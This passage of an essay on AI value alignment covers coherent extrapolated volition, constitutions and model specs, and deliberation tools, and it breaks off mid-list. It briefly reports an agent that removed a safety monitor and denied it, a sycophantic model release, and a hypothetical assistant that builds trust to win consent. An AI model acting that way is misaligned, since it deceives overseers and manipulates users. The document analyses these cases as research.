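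Extrapolation seems plausible for some people. Bob the conspiracy theorist holds false beliefs, and the "knew more" clause would remove them. Derek is a harder case because he wants to be a poet, but living as one would make him lose that ambition. The AI would have to predict whether he would still choose that life after imagining it fully. If the prediction depends on which part he imagines first, his present mind may not contain a rule for the AI to find.

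### Acting against a present wish

Extrapolation permits an AI to refuse what someone asks for. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders it to stop talking back. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. A person's present decision counts for something in CEV, but a prediction that the person would later be horrified can override it. Yudkowsky wants this partly because people once regarded slavery as normal, and we may be doing something comparable without noticing.

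He does not give human beings the same permission. A person helping a friend, Fred, should extrapolate only as far as Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's view if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. People are unreliable at extrapolating one another and too inclined to interfere for others' "own good". The case for allowing an AI more freedom therefore depends on the AI being better than people in both respects.

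Yudkowsky would prefer coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to set a few background rules that people can learn and predict, rather than manage individual lives. People's direct votes would replace CEV as their decisions come closer to their volitions. The programmers are allowed to switch the system off before its final launch, but not to adjust the result to their taste.

The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. But Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800, shown the year 2000, might well have wanted to prevent it, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who rejects whatever shocks him would lock in the values of his own time. If he accepts shocking outcomes because moral progress is often shocking, he may also approve a disaster.

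### Older theories of the ideal adviser

Philosophers had already defined what is good for a person in terms of an idealised version of that person. Arbital lists the work of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the closest predecessors of extrapolated volition. On such a view, as the philosopher Dale Dorsey summarises it, my good depends on what I would desire if I had, for example, full information or full experience. In Railton's 1986 version, my good depends on what my informed self would want for me as I actually am. An all-knowing Fred would not need a map himself, but he would want the actual Fred to carry one.

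David Sobel objected in 1994 that no adviser could have the experience needed to compare a person's possible lives fairly. The adviser would have to know what each life is like to live, and growing up in a closed religious community partly means not knowing the alternatives. Someone who had already lived a hundred other lives could not have that experience. The adviser could instead live each life without knowing about the others, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubted that anyone could weigh so many lives at once, or stay sane on recovering the memories. The adviser's standards might also vary with the life most recently lived, leaving several verdicts and no obvious way to choose between them.

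He added that a perfected self might see the actual person as we see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that they would be better off dead. A reader commenting on Arbital suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see someone who is misinformed but can improve. This is a sensible repair, but it gives up the full information that gave the adviser's verdict its authority.

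Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that how people respond to facts about a life depends on their personality. A shy person and a thrill-seeker take in the same facts about a life of adventure differently, and nobody can have both temperaments at once. An adviser with whatever traits it takes to appreciate every possible life might have so little in common with the actual person that her wishes would carry no special weight. Yudkowsky's notion of distance anticipates part of this objection, since his AI would let such a remote self warn the person but seldom direct them, but it doesn't settle Derek's case, because telling him whether to become a poet is direction.

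### The same arguments in a different order

The most serious objection to extrapolating even one person's values is that they may have no single end point. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's extrapolated values are the ones they would reach through a good process of learning and reflection.
2. Any such process has to present facts and arguments in some order, to a person in some mood, with some starting method for weighing them.
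3. Different orders, moods and methods, all of them reasonable, can lead the same person to different values.
4. Nothing about the person as they are now settles which of these processes is the right one.
5. Therefore there may be no single answer to what the person would come to value.

Suppose Nora cares much more about her daughter than about strangers, and she is about to hear two arguments. The first is that strong moral feelings are the best evidence we have about right and wrong, so a principle that clashes with them is probably mistaken. The second is that these feelings are products of evolution and upbringing, so a simple principle such as "everyone's welfare counts equally" should override them.

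Let q be Nora's trust in her moral feelings, from 0 to 1. If q is at least 0.5, the argument for trusting feelings convinces her and raises q to 0.8. If q is at most 0.5, the argument for discounting them convinces her and lowers q to 0.2. An argument that doesn't convince her leaves q unchanged.

| Nora's trust at the start | Hears "trust feelings" first | Hears "discount feelings" first |
|---|---|---|
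| 0.5 | Ends at 0.8 | Ends at 0.2 |
| 0.45, after a bad night | Ends at 0.2 | Ends at 0.2 |
| 0.55, after a good night | Ends at 0.8 | Ends at 0.8 |

If she starts at 0.5, whichever argument she hears first undermines the other. At 0.8 she keeps putting her daughter first, and at 0.2 she comes to think that she should treat strangers' children the same. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments, knows the same facts and has made no error of logic. Hearing the arguments again changes nothing at either 0.8 or 0.2, so more time doesn't help. In the other two rows, a night's sleep decides the outcome, whichever argument she hears first.

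An AI could run both orders and average the results, but that would give 0.5, which is where Nora was before she started thinking. Averaging is also a choice of method, and she might reject it.

The example shows that order can matter, but not that it often does. The evidence from real people is indirect. The Hong Kong chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues suggests that it matters which arguments people hear, but the researchers did not give anyone the arguments for both sides of the same case, so they did not test the effect of order.

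### Can anything settle which procedure is right?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines three possible ways to determine the right procedure for idealizing values and finds problems with each.

Extrapolation could use a neutral standard, such as what people would value if they had full information. Facts can correct a mother's mistakes about how to help her daughter, but they don't determine how she should weigh her daughter's interests against a stranger's. A fully informed mind might also be very strange. Joe Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal to the present Joe, who would rather create happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or his values may have gone wrong along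 the way. If there are no moral facts independent of what people value, there is no standard for judging which happened.

Extrapolation could instead follow the person's present views about how to reflect, but Nora may have no such views, or conflicting ones. Relying on them would also shield them from correction while leaving all her other values open to it. Yet someone may reasonably start to doubt their favourite method of reflection on learning that it would make them give up something they cherish. It is also unclear why a wish to be rid of a desire should always override the desire itself, as Fred's wish to outgrow hatred does.

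A third option is to use the procedure that the idealised person would choose, but this is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that person is. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help either, because both Noras approve of how they reached their views, and someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the book regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but would call it a revelation after reading it. An AI extrapolating the altruist's values has to decide whether the extrapolated altruist reads the book, and that decision may determine whether the resulting values are altruistic or egoistic.

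Carlsmith treats idealised selves as possible advisers and leaves the actual person to decide how far to follow each one. On his view, people partly create their values by choosing, so calculations about hypothetical selves cannot fully settle what those values are. If he is right, an AI that computes Nora's choice in advance leaves out what her own choosing would contribute, which gives some reason to prefer real reflection to a simulation of it.

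The strongest reply is that there is no single answer, but that this doesn't matter much. Carlsmith himself grants that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend his resources eating bricks or torturing cats. An AI could act on whatever nearly all reasonable procedures support and leave the rest alone. In Arbital's example, people would all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the former and let people choose their own pizza. One could go further and let the AI pick a reasonable procedure at random, on the grounds that almost any of them would lead to a far better world than we have now.

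This is a good reply when the alternative is catastrophe. It is much weaker for Nora, because both of her end points are reasonable and they lead to opposite advice. CEV would record a large spread and leave her to decide. If most important moral questions resemble hers, the AI would guard against disasters but offer little guidance on how people should live. Yudkowsky might not mind, since he guesses that people would want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than decide its future.

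Another reply is to proceed in small steps, each of which the person would approve beforehand. Nora would surely agree that she should think about her daughter when she is rested, has accurate information and is not being threatened. But these early steps remove only the most obvious faults in her thinking, and after them she still has to choose which argument to hear first.

### Would different people agree?

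Even if each person's values had a single end point, CEV would need those end points to agree. Yudkowsky argues that much disagreement comes from factual mistakes, poor reasoning and impulses people wish they did not have, so extrapolation would remove that disagreement. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, and goodwill to accumulate, as with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both wished everyone well.

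People who expect to disagree might still accept the same procedure. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American programmer to do. He wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, so they look for general advice that would correct even his deepest errors, then realise that they should follow it themselves. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle it by experiment. The comparison assumes that people are asking the same moral question, as the physicists are measuring the same electron, but Arbital itself says that people probably don't all embody the same implicit moral question.

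*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the framework on this point, arguing that people do not build their ethics on a shared human core and that humanity has no hidden goal for an AI to discover. If so, removing everyone's mistakes would still leave many different moralities.

Extrapolation might even increase disagreement. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* compares a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies are a poor guide to whether they are polite to a neighbour, a better guide to how they vote, and the best guide to how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Reality and other people restrain them in everyday life, but extrapolation moves them towards the questions on which they differ most. The post therefore suggests first finding humanity's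 coherent volition and then extrapolating it.

If everyone's present values are combined first, a majority that accepts slavery could outvote the abolitionists before anyone has reconsidered. A reply to the post proposes instead that the AI ask how people would react to particular situations they had lived through, so that slogans about ideal worlds would count for less. This would probably reduce the disagreement, though it relies on the AI to choose the situations.

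Where people still disagree, the AI needs a rule for compromise, and a bad rule can be worse than none. Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" lets representatives of different views bargain. In his original version, if talks fail, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to Arbital, crediting Thomas Cederborg with the point. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the other 99% would all create heaven. For someone in the majority, the value of letting the talks fail is

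0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An outcome with neither heaven nor hell is worth 0, so the majority would be better off giving the 1% control of all resources in exchange for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliable enough to implement CEV.

Arbital also considers the possibility that most people, fully extrapolated, would be selfish enough to allow artificial beings to be enslaved. It proposes extrapolating everyone, then letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors accept or reject the result. If that volition rejects it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down. In 2004 Yudkowsky warned against tinkering with CEV to make it come out "right" and insisted that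 programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The veto may be prudent, but it gives the contributors a larger vote than everyone else.

### Learning the direction of change from history

A developer could try to learn the rule of moral change from history instead of from people's minds. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to represent the people of that time. They then described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and world views.

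An AI model learns from the preferences of each century's historical model in chronological order. The Follow test scores how closely the AI's values match those of the century it has reached. The Predict test also rewards matching later centuries. In the Coevolve test, the AI's outputs also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how closely those people's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

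The researchers compared two approaches. "Lifelong" alignment simply retrains the AI on each century's preferences. "Extrapolative" alignment continues the recent trend and trains on the forecast. Preferences between two responses are recorded as +1 or −1, and the more complex of two forecasting methods requires

next value = 2 × current value − previous value

If a preference reversed from −1 to +1 in the latest century, the forecast is +3 for the next century and +5 for the one after. A preference that stayed at +1 remains at +1, so recent reversals get extra weight. Qiu and colleagues ran each approach with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. These are the best scores for each approach, where higher is better and scores are comparable only within a test:

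| Test | Training method | Lifelong | Extrapolative (more complex forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.75 |
| Follow | DPO | 7.03 | 6.68 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.25 | 29.49 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | RLHF | 38.65 | Failed |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Each approach won three of the six comparisons, and the simpler forecast never came first. An AI that made no forecast scored highest on Predict, the test that most directly rewards foresight. In the failed run, training had damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the table gives little reason to think that their AI learned a law of moral change.

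The models that stand in for historical people are a further weakness. Qiu and colleagues report that these models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree, and the texts used to train them are almost all in English. Every model also began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century version may have kept some modern attitudes.

Even a better forecast would not be an extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, but two of their tests reward closeness to later centuries, which is progress only if later values are better. Someone who thinks moral change is only drift could accept every score and see no progress. Arbital explicitly rejects predicting a future civilisation's opinions as a substitute for CEV, because the AI would influence those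 opinions. Even without that influence, it adds, people might by then have accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss while trying to modify their own brains.

Trends also reverse. In the ProgressGym texts, the prominence of religion peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped sharply after the seventeenth. An AI that extrapolated the trend from before the peak would have prepared for an increasingly religious future.

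No published test of extrapolation seems to have used the far more capable language models of 2025 and 2026. In a useful test, researchers could give volunteers like Nora the same arguments in different random orders over several weeks, after a language model had predicted each person's final view. They could then check whether the predictions were right and whether the order of the arguments affected people's final views.

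## Written constitutions and model specifications

A developer can write down how an AI should behave and train it on the text, instead of calculating what people would come to value. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have rewritten these documents more than once, though the word "constitution" suggests something more permanent. Still, each version records what its writers thought was right at the time, and a model keeps applying what it learned from that version until the company retrains it.

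### How Constitutional AI works

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections instead of dodging questions, and they wanted to train it without asking people to label harmful responses. They started from a model that already did what users asked, including harmful things. In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers:

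1. The researchers gave the model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. After it responded, they picked one of 16 written principles at random and asked the model to criticise its response by that principle.
3. The model rewrote the response to deal with the criticism.
4. They repeated the criticism and the rewriting up to four times, drawing a new principle each time.
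5. They trained a model on the rewritten responses, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, AI comparisons replaced some of the human ones. The newly trained model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle. The researchers used the judging model's probabilities as labels for training a reward model. If the first response received a probability of 0.8, for example, the label was 0.8, which in the Bradley–Terry formula pulls the reward model's two scores towards a gap of about 1.4 points. They trained the reward model on roughly 183,000 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

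Human values enter this procedure in several places. The researchers chose the principles in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way. Annotators still decided what counted as helpful. The principles use words like "harmful" and "unethical" without defining them, so the model interpreted them using what it had learned from the human writing in its training data.

Bai and colleagues also wanted to be able to change the objective without collecting new labels. If a company using RLHF wants its model to treat gambling differently, it has to pay annotators to compare new responses. With a constitution, it can edit a sentence and have a model redo the comparisons. This makes the objective much cheaper to change, but the method doesn't specify when to change it. Hiring new annotators would at least bring in their current opinions, while a list of principles written in 2022 stays the same until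 someone edits it.

### From sixteen principles to 84 pages

Anthropic published the first constitution for Claude in May 2023. Some of its principles came from the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced it in January 2026 partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations.

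Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the replacement, which is 84 pages long, tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Anthropic also makes the document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, with which all other guidance and training should agree. The newer text is supposed to shape the model's character as a whole, whereas in 2022 a model saw one principle at a time, as a test for one response.

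OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a document mainly for people, including staff, users and policymakers, who can use it to judge whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. The core of the Spec is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

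### The text, the reading and the reader

The text of a constitution or specification, the model's interpretation of it, and the values of the people who use the model can each change while the others stay the same. For example, a developer might rewrite a principle that tells an assistant to respect users' autonomy. A later model might also interpret the same wording differently. If Alice is on a diet and asks for a burger, an earlier model might just order it, while the later one reminds her of her diet. Or Alice's values might change, so that she wants an assistant that overrules her.

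OpenAI's guidance on influencing people changed a great deal in two and a half years. The 2024 defaults, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, include "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The February 2025 version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, instead told models not to steer users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. In the October 2026 version, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that followed the first default would leave a user's views alone, while one that followed the latest version might well ask the user to reconsider them. OpenAI had changed its view of what a good assistant does, though nothing suggests that the public's values had changed as much.

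Interpretation is harder to observe. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. The company tests its models on scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible and finds that newer models comply more, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by policies written after their training. The wording alone does not guarantee compliance, since the Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

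A constitution or specification can change users' values even if its writers don't intend it to. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant with a fixed constitution gradually moves its users' values towards that constitution. Telling a chatbot to stay neutral doesn't reliably prevent such changes. Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots that had instructions to promote no values, and the chatbots still shifted people's priorities for the length of a task.

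### What the current texts say

Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and tells Claude that parts of it will probably look mistaken in retrospect. The company asks Claude models for comments on the text but does not treat their approval as strong evidence that the text is right, because training on the text produced that approval. The same caution would apply to approval from users an assistant has influenced.

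Anthropic also treats ethics as unfinished. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open questions in science. One standard it hopes Claude will meet is the consensus that humanity's moral traditions might reach if they grew in ways people endorsed, an idea that resembles coherent extrapolated volition. Claude has much more freedom to revise its moral views than to act on the revised views. It should keep a strong preference for conventional conduct and treat a conclusion that clashes with widely shared norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, apply regardless of any argument against them.

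OpenAI takes no position on whether there is a true ethics. It holds that models often work in situations with "no one morally correct answer" that everyone can accept, and that more intelligence would not produce one. OpenAI says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it does not want models to pursue this goal on their own. It argues that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. It wants models to follow the chain of command instead, even when some people would dislike the result.

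The two companies' positions are closer on how their models may influence people. Anthropic tells Claude never to manipulate people, to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people, and to encourage independent thinking. It does allow Claude one way to change human values, which is to try to convince people through legitimate argument if it comes to understand a moral question better than they do. According to Constantin, OpenAI's model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

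OpenAI's new text also distinguishes what people ask for from what they would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. According to the passage, a model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision already made. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition could act on that prediction when it was confident enough, whereas OpenAI asks its model to consider such predictions but gives them no authority.

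Under the chain of command in OpenAI (2025), a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority if the two conflict, so Alice's request for fast food cancels her rule. If it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. Mowshowitz reports that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version. The new passage lets the model remind Alice why she made the rule, but her decision at that point prevails. This would be a poor default for someone who wants an assistant to hold them to a promise, as a recovering alcoholic might.

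| | Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Claude models | People inside and outside the company |
| Revision | Expected; Anthropic asks Claude models for comments | Continuous; prompted by feedback, faults, policy changes and new products |
| Ethics | An open inquiry that Claude can take part in, though it should act conventionally | No claim about which ethics is true; people decide through instructions, within limits |
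| Influence on users | No manipulation; little promotion of its own views; open argument allowed | Objective by default; helps people reflect and leaves the decision to them |
| Held firm in every conversation | Hard constraints | Root-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override |

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a text about character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Anthropic therefore gives the model more room to interpret, while OpenAI tries to settle more of the interpretation in writing and relies on frequent revision. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI has succeeded, because many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases.

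### Asking the public

Either text mostly reflects the views of the people who wrote it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried drawing up a constitution from public opinion instead, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the population, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own on Polis, an online platform. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

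Polis sorted the participants into two groups by opinion, though both groups agreed on most statements. The organisers kept the statements with wide support in both groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting text overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version placed more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

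Anthropic then trained one model on each text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across the nine categories tested. With only one model per text, it is hard to know whether the values in the public version or their wording caused the difference.

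OpenAI held a later exercise in 2025 with over 1,000 people from around the world and used it to revise its existing Model Spec. OpenAI reports that participants' preferences often matched the Spec as written. Where they differed, staff clarified the wording or drafted proposals for internal review. The company adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside, in its words, "based on principle or feasibility". When it published the 2026 revision, it again asked the public where they disagreed.

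A poll widens the range of people whose values count, but the text is still tied to the time it was written. A rule that requires broad agreement may even tie it more closely to that time, because it favours settled opinions and leaves out questions on which people are still changing their minds. Suppose a statement needs 70% support to be included, and a moral view now has 40% and gains three points a year. A poll held today would leave it out, and so would every annual poll for the next nine years. Such a rule is sensible for a company that wants few complaints, but the text will tend to lag behind moral change, and public backing could make its authors reluctant to alter it between polls.

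Repeated polls would let the text follow public opinion, but they would have the same weakness as every method that tracks preferences. By the second or third poll, many respondents would have spent years talking to models trained on the earlier results. If those models had shifted their views, the new text would record the shift as the will of the public. OpenAI's exercise avoids the rigidity of a strict agreement rule because staff can weigh each proposal, including unpopular ones, but it gives the public only an advisory role and leaves the decision to the company.

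### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* argues that no fixed text, however good, is enough to keep a capable AI aligned. The argument has five steps, and the first three draw on older work in philosophy:

1. Facts about what people choose or say do not settle what an AI ought to do. Someone who prefers one response to another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, and the record looks the same.
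2. Values such as liberty, equality and mercy conflict, and no common scale measures them all. No text can therefore rank them correctly for every case.
3. An AI in wide use creates situations that the authors did not foresee, and in those situations the words of the text can take on several meanings.
4. The known remedies for each problem depend on something that another of the problems rules out. For example, a developer can respond to conflicting values by keeping several objectives without ranking them, but this assumes that the objectives keep their meaning.
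5. A text that no longer changes will therefore fit worse and worse as the AI becomes more capable.

In one of the paper's examples, a company trains an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important, and at the time consent means that the user explicitly says yes. The assistant then becomes part of people's daily lives and builds their trust, because trusting users are easier to help. They now agree to things they would have refused without the relationship. The assistant still follows its instruction exactly, but the instruction no longer protects what the company cared about.

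The steps are not equally convincing. The first has less force against a constitution than against RLHF, because people drafting a constitution can state norms rather than infer them from behaviour. *The Specification Trap* replies that training still only checks whether an output matches the instruction, but that is a problem of getting a model to follow a text, and it would remain even if the text were perfect. The second step sets a standard that human judges also fail to meet, since a court that weighs liberty against safety has no common scale either. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. The experiments the paper cites, in which models acting as agents pursued misaligned objectives, don't support that step in particular. They show models behaving worse than earlier tests suggested, which can happen even when the text is fully up to date.

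The paper does accept fixed specifications for narrow tools that people monitor. It locates the trap in "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Neither company intends its text to be closed in this sense, so the argument applies to how well their revisions work.

### Can amendment and judgement keep up?

OpenAI defends its Model Spec on the grounds that it can be amended. It compares the Spec to a constitution combined with case law, because written principles cannot anticipate every case and someone has to rule on new cases as they arise. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe model behaviour up to three months ahead, and has added rules for AI agents, images and sound, and users under 18.

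This answers one of the paper's examples fairly well. An AI trained to be transparent may learn to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. *The Specification Trap* holds that new data cannot fix such a problem, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. Yet the paper itself distinguishes clear explanations from faithful ones in ordinary English. Once someone has noticed the distinction, developers can ask for faithful explanations in a constitution, though they may not be able to train a model to comply.

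Amendment works much less well in the consent example. A company usually learns that a rule has gone wrong when people complain, but users who have come to trust an assistant too much are unlikely to complain about it. Public feedback would suggest that the rule was working, just as Bob the conspiracy theorist would say he was happy with his recommendations. To discover the problem, the company would need evidence from outside the assistant's influence, such as the views of people who do not use it or what its users said they wanted before they started.

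Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. A model that understands why consent matters might notice during a conversation that approval won by building up dependence does not serve the purpose of consent, without waiting for anyone to amend the text. Anthropic reportedly replaced the 2023 constitution because Claude had trouble extending specific guidelines to new cases. The failure of the old guidelines gives this approach some support, but it does not show that explaining the reasons works.

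Relying on a model's judgement also makes decisions hard for people to examine. "Be helpful and harmless" names two values without specifying which takes priority, so the model has to decide. OpenAI objects that people could not debate where the limits should lie if the only rule were to be helpful and safe. A model's judgement is not fully open to change either. It comes from training that ended on some date, and a model that learned what people meant by "harm" at that time will confidently apply that meaning to new situations.

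Judgement and amendment make up for some of each other's faults. A model's judgement can cover the months before the authors notice a problem, and amendment lets people correct a model that has judged badly. They can probably handle most of the new situations that AI creates, as long as someone outside the situation can see the problem. They do much less to address slow changes in the values of the people making the corrections.

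### Who can change the text

A text that is easy to amend may come to serve the interests of the people who write it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. One of the document's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This goal is ordinary for a business, but it can conflict with users' interests, for instance when a controversial answer would help the user but embarrass the company.

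Anthropic has similar control over Claude's constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks how and when the company will amend it, and observes that the power of the United States Constitution lies in people's respect for it. Americans also have an amendment procedure that no single office controls, whereas Anthropic both writes Claude's constitution and must obey it. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the importance of Claude's constitution depends partly on who else gets a role in shaping it.

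The rules most exposed to this risk are those that limit influence over users. OpenAI commits to training models for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. The red lines in the 2025 Spec, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, include a promise not to let anyone use OpenAI's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. These promises matter because if a model earned money from engagement, shifting people's preferences towards using it more would be profitable. But the company can rewrite the document that contains them, and it would be most tempted to do so when keeping them cost it the most revenue.

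Publication offers some protection. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because the company has to make any change explicit. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 revision with the previous version line by line and found that a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. According to an AI model he consulted, the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also objected that OpenAI had removed the instruction to "love humanity" under the heading of style guidance. Outsiders can therefore see and criticise changes to the text, but they cannot stop them, or see changes in training that leave the text as it was.

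The Spec's levels of authority determine who can override a rule during a conversation, not how hard the rule is to amend, so they do not solve this problem. OpenAI can rewrite a root-level rule by the same process as a guideline about tone. A company could instead leave most of its specification easy to revise but require notice and outside consent before weakening the rules on manipulation. It would lose little ability to adapt to new situations, since it could still strengthen those rules at any time.

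## Tools that help people deliberate

A deliberation aid is an AI tool meant to help people examine their values or reach agreement, without deciding for them. Its developers assume that people form their considered values partly through reflection and discussion, so alignment should improve that process and take its results as guidance. People do this reflection themselves, unlike in extrapolation, where an AI simulates it. Developers of deliberation aids also want people to think before they give their opinions, whereas companies that consult the public about a constitution mostly record opinions as they stand, even on questions people have hardly thought about.

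On this assumption, a tool may change people's views as a by-product, and developers may prefer the views people hold afterwards to the ones they started with. That preference is risky because an AI that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist also wins that person's approval afterwards. A deliberation aid differs from that AI only in the quality of its process, so its developers can't justify it just by showing that people changed their minds or ended up agreeing.

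### Deliberation without AI

Deliberative polling gives a rough idea of what good discussion does on its own. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together with balanced briefing material and trained moderators, and then survey them again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on an event that brought 523 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed five policy areas in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions at home.

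Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals in the survey. By the end of the weekend, their average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, for instance among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals. The control group hardly changed.

Ten months later, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and any lasting effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. But voting intentions still differed a year after the event, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a lasting rise in political engagement.

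They also argue that the return to earlier views does not undermine the method, because a public consultation is meant to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a good defence of a poll that advises a government on one decision, but it works less well for an AI that serves the same people for years. By July 2020, an assistant trained on the participants' views in September 2019 would have been following positions that many of them had given up. To defend such an assistant, a developer would have to say that views formed under good conditions outrank both those people held before and those they hold later.

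### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. About five people each write a short opinion, in private, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
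2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
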